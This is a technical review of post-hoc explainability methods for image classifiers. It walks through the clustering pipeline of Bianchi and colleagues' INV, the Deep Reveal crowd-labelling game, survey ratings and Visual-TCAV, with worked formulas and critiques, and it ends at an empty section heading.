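In their master's thesis on image classifiers, *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach for Post-hoc Explainability*, De Santis and Bianchi describe an earlier version of the method and give reasons for most of its steps. The computation for one picture and one layer runs as follows.

1. **Weights.** The software saves the layer's feature maps after the ReLU and computes each map's Grad-CAM weight for the predicted class. The thesis uses a variant that sets a gradient to zero wherever it is negative or the map itself is zero, and only then takes the average. No weight can then be negative.
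2. **Normalisation.** It divides each weight by the layer's total, so that the weights add up to 1 and people can read them as percentages.
3. **Removal.** It drops every map whose weight is zero or less, and then those below a small threshold. This should remove noise while keeping 70–90% of the total weight.
4. **Min-max scaling.** It rescales each remaining map to run from 0 to 1. Two maps with the same pattern then count as similar even if one is ten times stronger.
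5. **Principal component analysis (PCA).** A map in VGG-16's third block has 3,136 values. PCA replaces them with 30 to 50 weighted combinations that preserve as much of the variation between maps as possible. This makes the next step affordable.
6. **t-SNE.** t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) places each map as a point in a space of very few dimensions, usually two, and tries to keep near neighbours together. De Santis and Bianchi chose it for its ability to bring out clusters.
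7. **Ward clustering.** Every point starts as its own cluster, and the software keeps merging the pair that adds least to the spread within clusters.
8. **Number of clusters.** It scores each result from 3 to 8 clusters and keeps the best. The upper limit keeps the picture readable and the naming work manageable.
9. **Merging.** It averages the maps in each cluster, using the weights from step 2, and adds up those weights to get the cluster's own weight.

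Ward's rule measures spread as the sum of squared distances from each point to the centre of its cluster. Merging clusters $P$ and $Q$, with centres $m_P$ and $m_Q$, raises this sum by

$$\Delta = \frac{|P|\,|Q|}{|P|+|Q|}\,\lVert m_P - m_Q\rVert^2$$

For two single points 2 units apart, the increase is 2. For two clusters of ten points with centres 2 units apart, it is 20, so at equal distances the rule merges small groups before large ones.

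Bianchi and colleagues rejected density-based clustering because it discards isolated points, which might be important feature maps. *CF-CAM* (2025) does use density-based clustering, but first sets aside the maps with the strongest responses so that the clustering cannot smooth them away. Bianchi and colleagues also rejected centroid-based methods, such as k-means, because they work best when clusters are round. This reason is weaker, because Ward's rule minimises the same spread as k-means and also favours round clusters.

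The score in step 8 is the average silhouette. For point $i$, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster:

$$s(i) = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A point with $a = 1$ and $b = 4$ scores 0.75. Scores near 1 mean tight, well-separated clusters, and scores near 0 mean that the clusters touch. The search starts at three clusters, so it always produces at least three, even when a layer detected only one or two distinct features in a picture.

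### Splitting the Grad-CAM sum

The merging rule in step 9 lets the cluster maps add back up to the original heat map. Write $w_k$ for the weight of feature map $A^k$, and sort the maps into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_n$. Cluster $C_i$ gets a weight $W_i$, the sum of its members' weights, and a cluster map $M_i$, their weighted average:

$$W_i=\sum_{k\in C_i} w_k,\qquad M_i=\frac{1}{W_i}\sum_{k\in C_i} w_k A^k$$

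Multiplying $M_i$ by $W_i$ cancels the division and leaves the cluster's part of the Grad-CAM sum. Every feature map belongs to exactly one cluster, so the parts add up to the whole:

$$W_1M_1+\dots+W_nM_n=\sum_k w_k A^k$$

Take three 2-by-2 maps:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\ w_1=0.3\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\ w_2=0.1\qquad A^3=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&5\end{pmatrix},\ w_3=0.6$$

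The first two highlight the left side, so suppose they form one cluster, and the third map forms another. The first cluster's weight is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and its map is

$$M_1=\frac{0.3A^1+0.1A^2}{0.4}=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The weighted cluster maps add up to

$$0.4\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+0.6\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1.2\\0.4&3\end{pmatrix}$$

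which is also $0.3A^1+0.1A^2+0.6A^3$. The maps must enter the average with their original values, since the scaled versions from step 4 would give a different sum.

The equation holds for any grouping. If the clustering had put $A^1$ with $A^3$ and left $A^2$ alone, the total would be the same. So the equation shows that merging preserves the sum, not that the groups correspond to features.

The sum also includes only the maps kept in step 3. In the first Grad-CAM example, the weights were 0.5 and −0.25, and the lower left cell was 0.75. Without the negative map, it would be 1. Removing maps can therefore change the Grad-CAM map, although De Santis and Bianchi write that it stays unchanged. Their claim is true only of the regrouping that follows.

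A cluster's weight is an average gradient, so it measures how strongly the logit would respond to a change in the maps, not how active they are. The weight can therefore differ from the cluster's share of the heat map. If all the values in $A^3$ were ten times smaller, its cluster would still have a weight of 60%, but it would supply only 0.42 of a sum of 2.82, or 15%.

Gradients can also be too low. Suppose a logit rises by 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the feature is at 2, its gradient is zero, and step 3 discards it even though it raised the logit. The later *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024), which shares three of INV's four authors, avoids this problem by applying integrated gradients to the feature maps. It averages the gradient as a layer's activations grow from zero to their actual values, then multiplies the average by those values. In the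 example, the average gradient is 0.5, so the contribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. At any layer, these contributions add up to the difference between the actual logit and the logit the network would give if that layer were all zeros.

### How much of each layer remains

After the clustering, Bianchi and colleagues remove cluster maps with little weight. The threshold is

$$th=\max\left(\frac{\max(\text{weights})}{3},\ \frac{\mathrm{avg}(\text{weights})}{2}\right)$$

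Suppose a layer has five clusters with weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05. The threshold is the higher of a third of the largest weight (0.10) and half the average weight (0.075), so it is 0.10, and the last two clusters are removed. Half the average is the higher value only when most clusters have similar weights. For example, with four clusters at 0.20 and one at 0.08, the threshold is 0.088, which removes the lightest cluster.

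Bianchi and colleagues tried the method on a version of VGG-16 that they had trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The classes, which De Santis and Bianchi list, include churches, parachutes, chainsaws, golf balls and tench, a kind of fish. The researchers picked five correctly classified pictures per class, 50 in all, and analysed the last nine of the thirteen convolutional layers. They left out the first four because those layers mainly detect edges and outlines, and because they had a limited number of people to name the maps. The explanation therefore starts at the fifth layer, although the paper describes the method as explaining the entire feature extraction process.

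The next table gives their averages over the 50 pictures. The "concentration" column is the weight kept divided by the share of maps kept. It would be 1 if every map in the layer had the same weight.

| Layer | Maps in layer | Maps kept | Weight kept | Concentration | Cluster maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| block3_conv1 | 256 | 52.7% | 70.2% | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| block3_conv2 | 256 | 51.4% | 68.6% | 1.3 | 4.4 |
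| block3_conv3 | 256 | 46.2% | 65.2% | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| block4_conv1 | 512 | 46.5% | 71.9% | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| block4_conv2 | 512 | 44.9% | 72.1% | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| block4_conv3 | 512 | 35.9% | 72.6% | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| block5_conv1 | 512 | 30.4% | 73.8% | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| block5_conv2 | 512 | 25.4% | 72.5% | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| block5_conv3 | 512 | 14.6% | 78.4% | 5.4 | 3.3 |

The nine averages in the last column add up to about 39 cluster maps per picture, which matches the total of 1,954 for all 50 pictures. Roughly 135 feature maps carry 70.2% of the weight in block3_conv1, while about 75 carry 78.4% in block5_conv3. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the weight is more concentrated in deeper layers, so a few clusters can hold more of the relevant information.

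The trend is clear, and it fits the idea that late filters are more specific to a class, but the way the software computes weights may exaggerate it. The thesis also reports 1,954 cluster maps, so the paper's numbers probably come from the variant in step 1, which sets the gradient to zero wherever a map is inactive. A late filter for dog faces will be inactive almost everywhere on a photograph of a church, so it will get almost no weight, while an edge filter will be active across most photographs. Some of the concentration may therefore reflect how often the filters respond.

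Individual feature maps were removed if they carried less than 0.35% of the layer's weight in block 3, or less than 0.175% in blocks 4 and 5. These thresholds are about nine tenths of an equal share, which would be 0.39% among 256 maps and 0.195% among 512. They are strict for the earlier layers, where the weight is spread thinly. In block3_conv3, the cuts removed more than a third of the layer's weight.

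### The church

The paper's main example is a photograph of a church. In the last column, the cluster maps highlight the steeple, the cross and the roof, and the steeple has the largest weight. Bianchi and colleagues observe that the focus on these parts increases with depth. The maps in the earlier columns also include the roof and steeple, but they emphasize shape and outline more.

The INV separates the three parts and gives each a weight, whereas Grad-CAM at the last layer would combine them into a single heat map. People can also check this explanation, for example by painting out the cross and running the network again.

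The example also shows how much the final picture depends on the players' choice of words. The second cluster map in block5_conv1 mostly covers the sky, but players named it after parts of the church because they were trying to guess the class. In the last layer, "cross" and "crucifix" appear as separate features, and earlier columns have both "tower" and "steeple". The software merges cluster maps in the same layer when they share their top name, and adds up their weights. When players use different words for the same object, its weight stays split, and each feature looks less important than the merged one would.

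In the thesis, merging by name reduced the 1,954 cluster maps to 1,192, or from about 4.3 per layer to 2.6. The clustering had often separated feature maps that people described with the same word. Some of these separations may have been mistakes, but others may have reflected real differences that a single word hides, such as the difference between a roof's outline and its texture.

### Different features in the same place

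INV doesn't solve the problem of the cat's nose, because it treats two feature maps as similar when they highlight the same part of the picture, and whiskers and fur overlap there.

The earlier example had two maps that might stand for whiskers and fur:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Min-max scaling turns them into

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.25&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

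which are only 0.25 apart. A map that highlighted the upper right corner alone would be more than 1.4 away from either. In a layer with many other maps, the clustering would probably put whiskers and fur together and show one cluster map over the nose. A network with a single nose filter would produce much the same picture.

De Santis and colleagues acknowledge in *Visual-TCAV* that several maps can be active in one region while detecting different patterns. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) found that even filters that respond to similar objects, such as the VGG-16 filters for dogs' legs, can have different roles. INV therefore works best when the features are in different places, like the steeple and the roof, and worst for colour, texture and shape, which often occupy the same pixels.

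The groups also apply to only one picture, because the software clusters the maps again for each picture. A filter may belong to the "roof" group for one church and the "sky" group for another. Bianchi and colleagues suggest naming the filters themselves in future work, so that people would only have to name them once.

### Reading from one column to the next

Bianchi and colleagues do not measure whether the roof in one column of an INV feeds into the roof in the next, although the left-to-right layout suggests that it does. Each filter in block5_conv2 takes input from all 512 maps in block5_conv1, including those that the software discarded. The "roof" cluster maps in the two layers may be connected, or they may just cover the same part of the photograph.

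The percentages can't be compared across columns either, because step 2 makes every layer add up to 100%. If "roof" has 20% in one layer and 40% in the next, its share of the layer's weight has doubled, but its effect on the logit may have stayed the same or fallen. De Santis and Bianchi leave the weights out of one summary that combines all the layers, warning that the weights may lose their meaning when averaged across shallow and deep layers.

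Ablation, which means switching off part of the network, would test both the weights and the links. Someone could set all the feature maps in the steeple cluster to zero, run the remaining layers and measure how far the "church" logit falls. If the steeple is the most important feature, removing it should lower the logit more than removing the cross or the roof. The same run would test the links by showing which cluster maps in later layers weaken. Bianchi and colleagues report no such test, so support for their weights depends on the evidence for Grad-CAM's weights, which are least reliable in shallow layers.

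### What t-SNE does to the groups

The clustering and the silhouette score both work on distances, but t-SNE does not preserve distances. It converts them into probabilities that two points are neighbours. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between maps $i$ and $j$ after PCA, then

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ sets roughly how many neighbours point $i$ has. t-SNE then arranges the points in the plane so that probabilities computed in a similar way from their new positions match the original ones as closely as possible.

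*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that t-SNE can make weak clusters look strong. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and each term in the denominator of the formula by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. The probabilities do not change, so t-SNE produces exactly the same plots.

The clusters themselves can change a lot. Suppose all distances are 1 within clusters and 4 between them, which gives a silhouette score of 0.75. Adding 99 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 16 to 100 and 115, so the distances become 10 and about 10.7, and the score drops to 0.07. Bergam and colleagues prove that a t-SNE plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score as close to zero as one likes. They also altered a real dataset of 2,638 cells so that its clusters were far weaker, and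 its plot was hard to tell apart from the original's.

A high silhouette score in step 8 of INV may therefore reflect t-SNE more than the feature maps. The proof does not show that INV's groups are spurious, because it uses weak clusters in almost as many dimensions as there are points, while INV gives t-SNE 30 to 50 dimensions for between 75 and 240 maps. Bergam and colleagues also cite proofs that t-SNE does separate clusters that are far enough apart in the original data. Maps that highlight a steeple and maps that highlight a lawn probably meet that condition, but block 3 maps that respond to edges all over the picture may not.

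t-SNE can also err in the other direction. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, present real datasets with strong clusters that t-SNE failed to show, and neither different settings nor better optimisation helped. Unusual points are a further difficulty. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot place one point far away from all the others, and in their experiments it often absorbed distant points into the main clusters. Bianchi and colleagues chose hierarchical clustering partly to avoid losing unusual feature maps, but t-SNE may already have moved such maps into a crowd before the clustering starts.

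Changing the groups does not change the Grad-CAM sum, but it can change what people see. In the example with five clusters, suppose t-SNE had split the largest one, with a weight of 0.30, into two clusters of 0.15. The largest weight would then be 0.20, and the threshold would drop from 0.10 to 0.067. The cluster with a weight of 0.08 would pass the threshold, so the viewer would see five cluster maps instead of three, and a different feature would come first.

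*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (2017) makes a case for using t-SNE before clustering, and raises the questions of whether the clusters in a plot match those in the data and how stable they are when the preprocessing changes. Both are easy to investigate for INV. Researchers could run t-SNE from several random starting points and count how often the same feature maps end up together. They could compute the silhouette score on the PCA vectors, before applying t-SNE. They could also run Ward clustering without t-SNE, since it takes very little time on a few hundred vectors of 50 numbers. If the steeple, cross and roof still formed separate groups, the church example would be much more convincing.

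## Deep Reveal: crowd labels for the grouped features, and how users rated the result

A cluster map shows where a group of filters responded, but it has no name. Bianchi and colleagues collect names through *Deep Reveal*, a web game in which players guess the subject of a picture from the part a cluster map highlights. Names make an INV easier to read. They also make it possible to combine explanations of different pictures, because software can match the word "roof" across photographs more easily than patches of pixels.

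### How the game works

Each round uses one cluster map. The software turns the map into a mask, which shows the highlighted part of the photograph and hides the rest. A round has three steps.

1. The player looks at the visible part and picks a class from a random selection of the network's classes.
2. A player who can't tell may ask for a hint, which reveals a larger part of the picture. After five hints, the player may also resign.
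3. After guessing, the player types the features that helped.

Players earn fewer points the more they reveal, and a leaderboard ranks them.

Masking is meant to keep players from naming the subject of the picture instead of the highlighted feature. If a cluster map highlights the grass on a soccer field, a player who sees the whole picture may write "soccer field", while one who sees only the highlighted part is more likely to write "grass". Players guess before they write so that they focus on details that distinguish one class from another. They write in their own words because a list of options could suggest features they hadn't noticed. The game also includes screening images, which let the researchers discard answers from unreliable players.

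The researchers shared the game with 210 people, mostly computer engineering students, who could answer in Italian or English. The thesis by De Santis and Bianchi reports 9,968 raw labels for the 1,954 cluster maps, or about five per map, so each name depends on a few answers.

On the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, players gave the game 80.9 out of 100, which is at about the 90th percentile. On the NASA Task Load Index, where lower is better, it scored 38.1 out of 100, which Bianchi and colleagues consider somewhat high. Many players complained that some pictures were much harder than others, and some didn't know the names of the parts they saw. The researchers suggest including experts, but warn that experts' labels could make the network's features seem more specific than they are. They also suggest showing a slightly larger area when a cluster map has a low weight. This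 would make the game fairer, but players would be naming things that the map highlighted less strongly.

### Earlier games and labelling tasks

The hints in Deep Reveal are based on Peekaboom, an older game in which one player uncovers parts of a picture and the other guesses what it shows. *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2021) replaced the first player with a saliency method. A worker first sees the 5% of pixels that the method ranks highest. If the worker guesses wrong or answers "I don't know", more pixels appear. About 3,200 workers played with pictures of food and animals. Each method's score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of pixels shown. Lu and colleagues also ran automated tests, including a deletion test that uses a classifier's accuracy.

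| Method | Crowd score, food | Crowd score, animals | Deletion score, food (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.752 | 0.159 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.696 | 0.060 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.592 | 0.072 |
| Plain gradients | 0.396 | 0.608 | 0.087 |
| Random pixels | 0.334 | 0.354 | 0.140 |

Grad-CAM ranked first with the crowd but last in the deletion test, below random pixels. Lu and colleagues think it did well with people because its coarse maps uncover connected regions, which are easier to recognise than scattered dots. They treat the crowd's ranking as the ground truth for how interpretable a method is to humans. The ranking is a reasonable measure of how easily people recognise the revealed regions, but not of faithfulness. For example, guided backpropagation ranked second with the crowd, although Adebayo and colleagues had found that its pictures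 barely change when the network's weights are random. The deletion score isn't a reliable measure of faithfulness either, because deleting scattered pixels resembles adding noise, which can itself fool a classifier.

The workers in that study only chose from given class names. *What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) collected descriptions of features. In its system, SECA, annotators see a picture with its saliency map, draw boxes around the highlighted things, and name each thing and its attributes, such as "hair" with "short" and "black". The software groups similar words and builds a table with one row per picture and one column per concept. Statistical tests then find the concepts, or combinations of them, that are associated with each predicted class.

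Balayn and colleagues tested SECA on networks with known biases. In one dataset for telling men from women, they printed a date on every picture of one sex and a date with a time on every picture of the other. "Hour" and "minute" had the highest association, 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also retrained a network on only sharks, lobsters and tench. SECA linked the sharks to water, the lobsters to plates, and the tench to grass and trees, but did not find these backgrounds for the original network. The researchers annotated the pictures themselves in these tests, so the results show how SECA performs with careful labels.

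SECA compares labels statistically across many pictures, which gives some evidence that a concept matters to the network. It can still pick up things that are merely near the important feature. In one of the datasets with printed text, "coat" had an association of only 0.19 but passed the significance test because the coats were next to the text.

Two other methods collect features without a trained network. In one, described by De Santis and Bianchi, Mishra and Rzeszotarski showed people correctly labeled pictures and asked them to outline the object and the features they had used to identify it. *EXP-Crowd* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) proposes a two-player game. One player sees a picture and the name of the object in it, and the other tries to identify the object by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether it has a tail. When the answer is yes, the first player outlines the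 feature if it is visible.

Tocchetti and colleagues designed the game this way because people who describe a picture may mention only what it shows. A player who can't see it may also ask about hidden or abstract features. The game is useful for finding out what people know about cats, but not what a network detected in a particular photograph. In Deep Reveal, the network selects the region and people name it.

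### From answers to labels

Players may write "bell tower", "the steeple" or "steple" for the same thing, so the answers need cleaning. The software first sorts them by the class the player guessed and deletes the class name from each answer. Otherwise "ear of the dog" and "dog paws" might count as similar because both contain "dog".

Next, Sentence-BERT, a language model, converts each answer into a vector of numbers, giving phrases with similar meanings similar vectors. The software measures the similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

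$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It then groups the answers by complete linkage, which measures how close two groups are by their least similar members. If "tower" is close to "steeple" and "steeple" is close to "cross", but "tower" is far from "cross", complete linkage would not group all three just because "steeple" is close to both others. Each group is named after the word in it that is closest to the group as a whole, and groups whose names are forms of the same word are merged.

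De Santis and Bianchi did much of this by hand in the thesis. They split the answers into single words, removed words such as "the", checked the translations, and mapped synonyms to one word, so that "column", "pillar" and "pilaster" all became "pillar". This gave 12,082 single-word labels. The translations needed checking because one of the classes is gas pumps, and "Esso" is both an oil company and the Italian for "it". Sentence-BERT saves labour, but it can miss pairs such as "logo" and "brand", which usually mean different things but may refer to the same part of a picture.

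Each label then gets a score for how well it fits the cluster map. If $n$ players gave the label and used $h$ hints between them, the score is

$$\text{score}=q\,(n-0.1\,h)$$

where $q$ is 1 if at least one of these players guessed the class correctly, and 1/4 if they all guessed wrong.

For example, players label a cluster map that covers a church's steeple. Four write "steeple" and guess correctly after using 0, 0, 1 and 2 hints, so that label scores 4 − 0.3 = 3.7. Two others write "pole" and guess "gas pump" after 1 and 3 hints, so their label scores (2 − 0.4)/4 = 0.4, and "steeple" ranks first. When the software merges two cluster maps that share a top label, it also averages their label scores.

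The rule works less well when the highlighted part is a poor clue to the class. Suppose a cluster map covers only the sky above the church. Three players guess "parachute" without a hint and write "sky". Their label scores 3/4 = 0.75. Two others use all five hints, see the steeple, guess "church", and write "steeple". Their label scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the sky gets the label "steeple". Something like this may explain the mislabelled sky in the paper's church example.

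Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that labels may be imprecise for features that carry little information about the class. Using only labels from players who took no hints would be a simple remedy, but it would leave many maps with fewer than five answers. For pictures that the network gets wrong, the researchers also suggest using only labels from players who made the same mistake.

### What 165 people thought of the explanations

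Bianchi and colleagues also ran a survey comparing INV with Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. LIME changes parts of the picture and estimates each region's importance from the changes in the output. SHAP estimates each pixel's contribution using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among the players who produced it. The survey also included a simplified INV that showed only the last layer, with one label per cluster map.

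Participants read a short description of each method and saw four explanations from it, always for the same four pictures. They rated each method on five scales from 1 to 7. Of the 165 participants, 71% had a background in AI. These are the average ratings:

| Scale | INV | Simplified INV | Grad-CAM | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 5.92 | 6.05 | 5.99 | 4.95 | 4.80 |
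| Usefulness | 5.92 | 5.90 | 5.91 | 4.87 | 4.96 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.74 | 5.76 | 5.62 | 4.66 | 4.56 |
| Informativeness | 5.82 | 5.41 | 5.02 | 4.14 | 4.00 |
| Satisfaction | 5.83 | 5.74 | 5.57 | 4.18 | 4.39 |

INV differed significantly from all the other methods only on the informativeness scale, where it scored 0.80 points higher than Grad-CAM, or about half a standard deviation. On the other four scales, INV, simplified INV and Grad-CAM did not differ significantly.

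The simplified version, which splits the last layer's heat map into named parts, raised informativeness from 5.02 to 5.41. Adding the earlier layers and the extra labels raised it by about as much again, to 5.82. People therefore seem to value seeing the sequence of layers, and the additional detail did not noticeably reduce understandability. But a display with nine columns, percentages and names contains more information than a single heat map, so a higher informativeness rating is unsurprising.

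The ratings record how participants felt about the explanations, so a high score for "usefulness" does not mean that anyone performed a task better. Participants did not have to predict the network's answer or find an error, and the network had classified all the pictures correctly. The trustworthiness scores are also limited, because people cannot tell by looking at an INV whether its weights and labels match what the network computes. An INV with the wrong labels might have received similar scores if the labels suited the pictures.

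### From five pictures to a class

The labels also make a global explanation possible. For a given class and layer, Bianchi and colleagues collect the top label of every cluster map from all the pictures of that class. They weight each label by the average weight of the cluster maps where it ranked first, and they show some of these maps as examples.

This average shows how much a feature weighs when it appears, but not how often it appears. Suppose "person" has a weight of 40% in one picture and is missing from the other four, while "scales" has 40% in all five. Both labels then average 40%. De Santis and Bianchi partly correct for this by ordering the features by the sum of their label scores, so that common labels come first. They describe their global explanations as preliminary because five pictures may not represent a class.

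For the paper's example, the tench, Bianchi and colleagues tested the top five labels for the last convolutional layer with TCAV, using 20 to 30 example pictures per concept and 50 random runs. All five had high, statistically significant TCAV scores. "Person" was important on both measures, which the researchers take as a sign of slight overfitting. Balayn and colleagues also noted that tench pictures often include a fisherman, so the network may have learned to use people as a clue.

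"Eye" had a high weight in the INV but a slightly lower TCAV score than the others. Bianchi and colleagues suggest this is because the two methods used different gradients. INV uses the gradient of the logit, while the TCAV they ran uses the gradient of the loss, which also depends on the other classes. For example, if the only class besides "tench" were the English springer, a breed of dog, and an eye raised both logits by 1, the "tench" logit would be higher but the probabilities and the loss would not change. An eye can therefore be evidence for a fish without helping to distinguish it from a dog.

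The check supports the labels to some extent, because TCAV tests the concepts with separate example pictures rather than with what players wrote. But it covers only one class, and all five concepts passed. It would have been more convincing if Bianchi and colleagues had also tested plausible labels that INV ranked low, and these had failed. A TCAV score also reflects only the direction of an effect, so it cannot confirm the weights.

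### A person's clue and the network's clue

The main objection to Deep Reveal, which De Santis and Bianchi raise themselves, is that the feature that lets a person guess the class may not be the one the network uses. The network determines which region the player sees, but the player names it while looking for whatever makes the picture recognisable. If two networks highlight the same region but use different features in it, their cluster maps will get the same labels.

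In one of the thesis's findings, for example, the labels suggested that the network associated the colour orange with a chainsaw's motor. The cluster map shows that the network responded to the motor, and players noticed that the motor was orange. The network may have used the colour, the shape of the casing or the edge where the casing meets the blade. The game cannot show which, because these features occupy the same pixels, like the whiskers and fur in the cat's nose example.

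People and networks may also rely on different parts of the picture. Lu and colleagues point out that a network may recognise an airplane from the sky behind it, whereas a person would probably look at the airplane. Masking helps because players have to work with the region the network highlighted. De Santis and Bianchi report that the labels revealed some background clues, such as trees for chainsaws and a golf club for golf balls. If a cluster map covers only trees, "tree" at least correctly describes where the evidence is.

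De Santis and Bianchi reply that the labels need further validation and propose combining the method with TCAV, which the later paper does for the tench. The paper includes no removal test. For the chainsaw, someone could recolour the motor grey, keep its shape, and check whether the logit falls. Another test would be to run Deep Reveal on cluster maps from a network with random weights. If players gave much the same names as they did for the trained network, the names would mostly reflect the photographs.

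### Visual-TCAV

The group's later method, Visual-TCAV, starts from a concept instead of a region. As in TCAV, an analyst supplies example pictures of the concept, such as "striped". De Santis and colleagues extend TCAV with a heat map of where the network detects the concept in a particular picture and a number for how much the concept contributes to the prediction.

The method first takes the average activations for the concept pictures and subtracts the average for random pictures. It averages this difference over all positions, which gives one number $p_k$ for each feature map, showing how strongly that map responds to the concept. The concept's heat map is then

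$$M=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k p_k A^k\Big)$$

This has the same form as Grad-CAM, but the weights measure the link to the concept instead of to the class. The software rescales the heat map to run from 0 to 1, using typical values from the concept pictures and the random ones, so that the "striped" map for a picture without stripes should stay mostly dark.

To measure the contribution to a class, the method applies integrated gradients to the feature maps. It keeps the positive contributions and scales them so that, for the class whose logit rises most, they add up to 1. If $G^k_{ij}$ is the scaled contribution of map $k$ at row $i$, column $j$, the concept's attribution is

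$$a=\sum_{i,j}\hat M_{ij}\sum_k \hat p_k\,G^k_{ij}$$

Here $\hat M$ is the rescaled heat map, and $\hat p_k$ is $p_k$ with negative values set to zero and the largest value scaled to 1.

The formula can separate features that overlap. Suppose two feature maps are active at one position on a cat's nose and contribute 0.4 and 0.1 to "cat". The values of $\hat p$ are 1 and 0.2 for "whiskers", and 0.1 and 1 for "fur". If both heat maps have the value 1 there, the attributions are

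$$a_{\text{whiskers}}=1\times0.4+0.2\times0.1=0.42,\qquad a_{\text{fur}}=0.1\times0.4+1\times0.1=0.14$$

The heat maps are the same at this position, but whiskers count three times as much as fur. The two attributions add up to 0.56, more than the 0.5 that the feature maps contributed, because both concepts share those maps. De Santis and colleagues warn against adding up attributions for different concepts.

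This can help explain mistakes. When one network classified an ox as a dalmatian, "spotted" accounted for more than half of the "dalmatian" logit.

### Tests of Visual-TCAV against known answers

De Santis and colleagues adapted the caption test that Kim and colleagues had used for TCAV, keeping the same three classes. Instead of captions, they added a letter in a coloured square ("Z" for zebras, "T" for taxis and "C" for cucumbers) to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training pictures. They trained one network on each version, then tested all five on pictures with the wrong letters. Only a network that relied on the object rather than the letter should still classify these pictures correctly.

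The attributions mostly matched these results. As accuracy on cucumbers fell, the attribution of "cucumber" fell and that of the letter "T" rose. The network trained with letters on every picture unexpectedly ignored the "Z" and classified a picture as a zebra whenever the picture had neither of the other two letters. Visual-TCAV gave "Z" an attribution of almost zero, which is correct but does not show that the network relied on the absence of the other two letters.

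Ordinary TCAV did worse. For the networks trained with letters, it gave high scores to both objects and letters, even when accuracy showed that one mattered much more. This also weakens the tench check, because a high TCAV score for "eye" or "person" may not show how much the network relies on that concept.

De Santis and colleagues then asked GPT-5, a language model that can also process images, to judge from the explanations whether the object or the letter had mattered more. It was right 98.33% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 71.67% with Grad-CAM, and 65.83% with integrated gradients on the pixels. The comparison favours Visual-TCAV, because its explanations included the names of both concepts and a number for each, while the other methods provided only a heat map. "Don't know" also counted as wrong. GPT-5 gave that answer for 15% of the Grad-CAM maps and was right about 84% of the time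 on the rest. A test with people might give different results.

The most direct evidence comes from a removal test on larger networks. At each position, the researchers measured how far the activations $A_{ij}$ point in the concept's direction $p$:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}\cdot p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}$$

They removed the part of $\alpha$ that exceeded the average for random pictures, in ten equal steps, and recorded the class's logit at each step. For example, if the activations are (3, 1), the direction is (1, 0) and the random average is 1, then $\alpha$ is 3, the excess is 2, and the activations end up as (1, 1). If the attributions are right, removing the concept with the highest attribution should lower the logit most. The next table gives the average logit during removal, for concepts ranked by their attribution.

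| Network | Highest-ranked concept | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 14.23 | 18.37 | 18.87 |
| InceptionV3 | 11.00 | 12.10 | 12.96 |
| VGG-16 | 9.68 | 10.32 | 10.75 |
| ResNet50V2, trained on faces | 5.87 | 8.70 | – |

The order matches the prediction in every row. The test covers 49 pairs of concept and class, with 200 pictures for each. It is less demanding for ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3 because little more than averaging and one fully connected layer follows their last feature maps, so the attribution and the removal involve nearly the same calculation. The result for VGG-16 is stronger evidence because that network has three fully connected layers, though the differences are smaller.

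The removal test also uses the same direction $p$ as the attribution. It shows that the direction matters to the network, but not that it means "striped". To judge what it means, users have to rely on the example pictures and on whether the heat map highlights the stripes.

Visual-TCAV avoids Deep Reveal's main problem because the name no longer depends on what a player finds helpful. But someone has to think of the concept first, and the method can't show whether an important one is missing. An INV divides up whatever the network highlighted, so it can draw attention to a fisherman whom nobody thought to test for. Deep Reveal's labels could supply the concepts for Visual-TCAV to measure, one picture at a time. Defining concepts by hand takes domain knowledge and effort, so Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*,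 aim to extract them automatically from the network's activations.

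## ConceptExtract: users teach the system which visual concepts to look for

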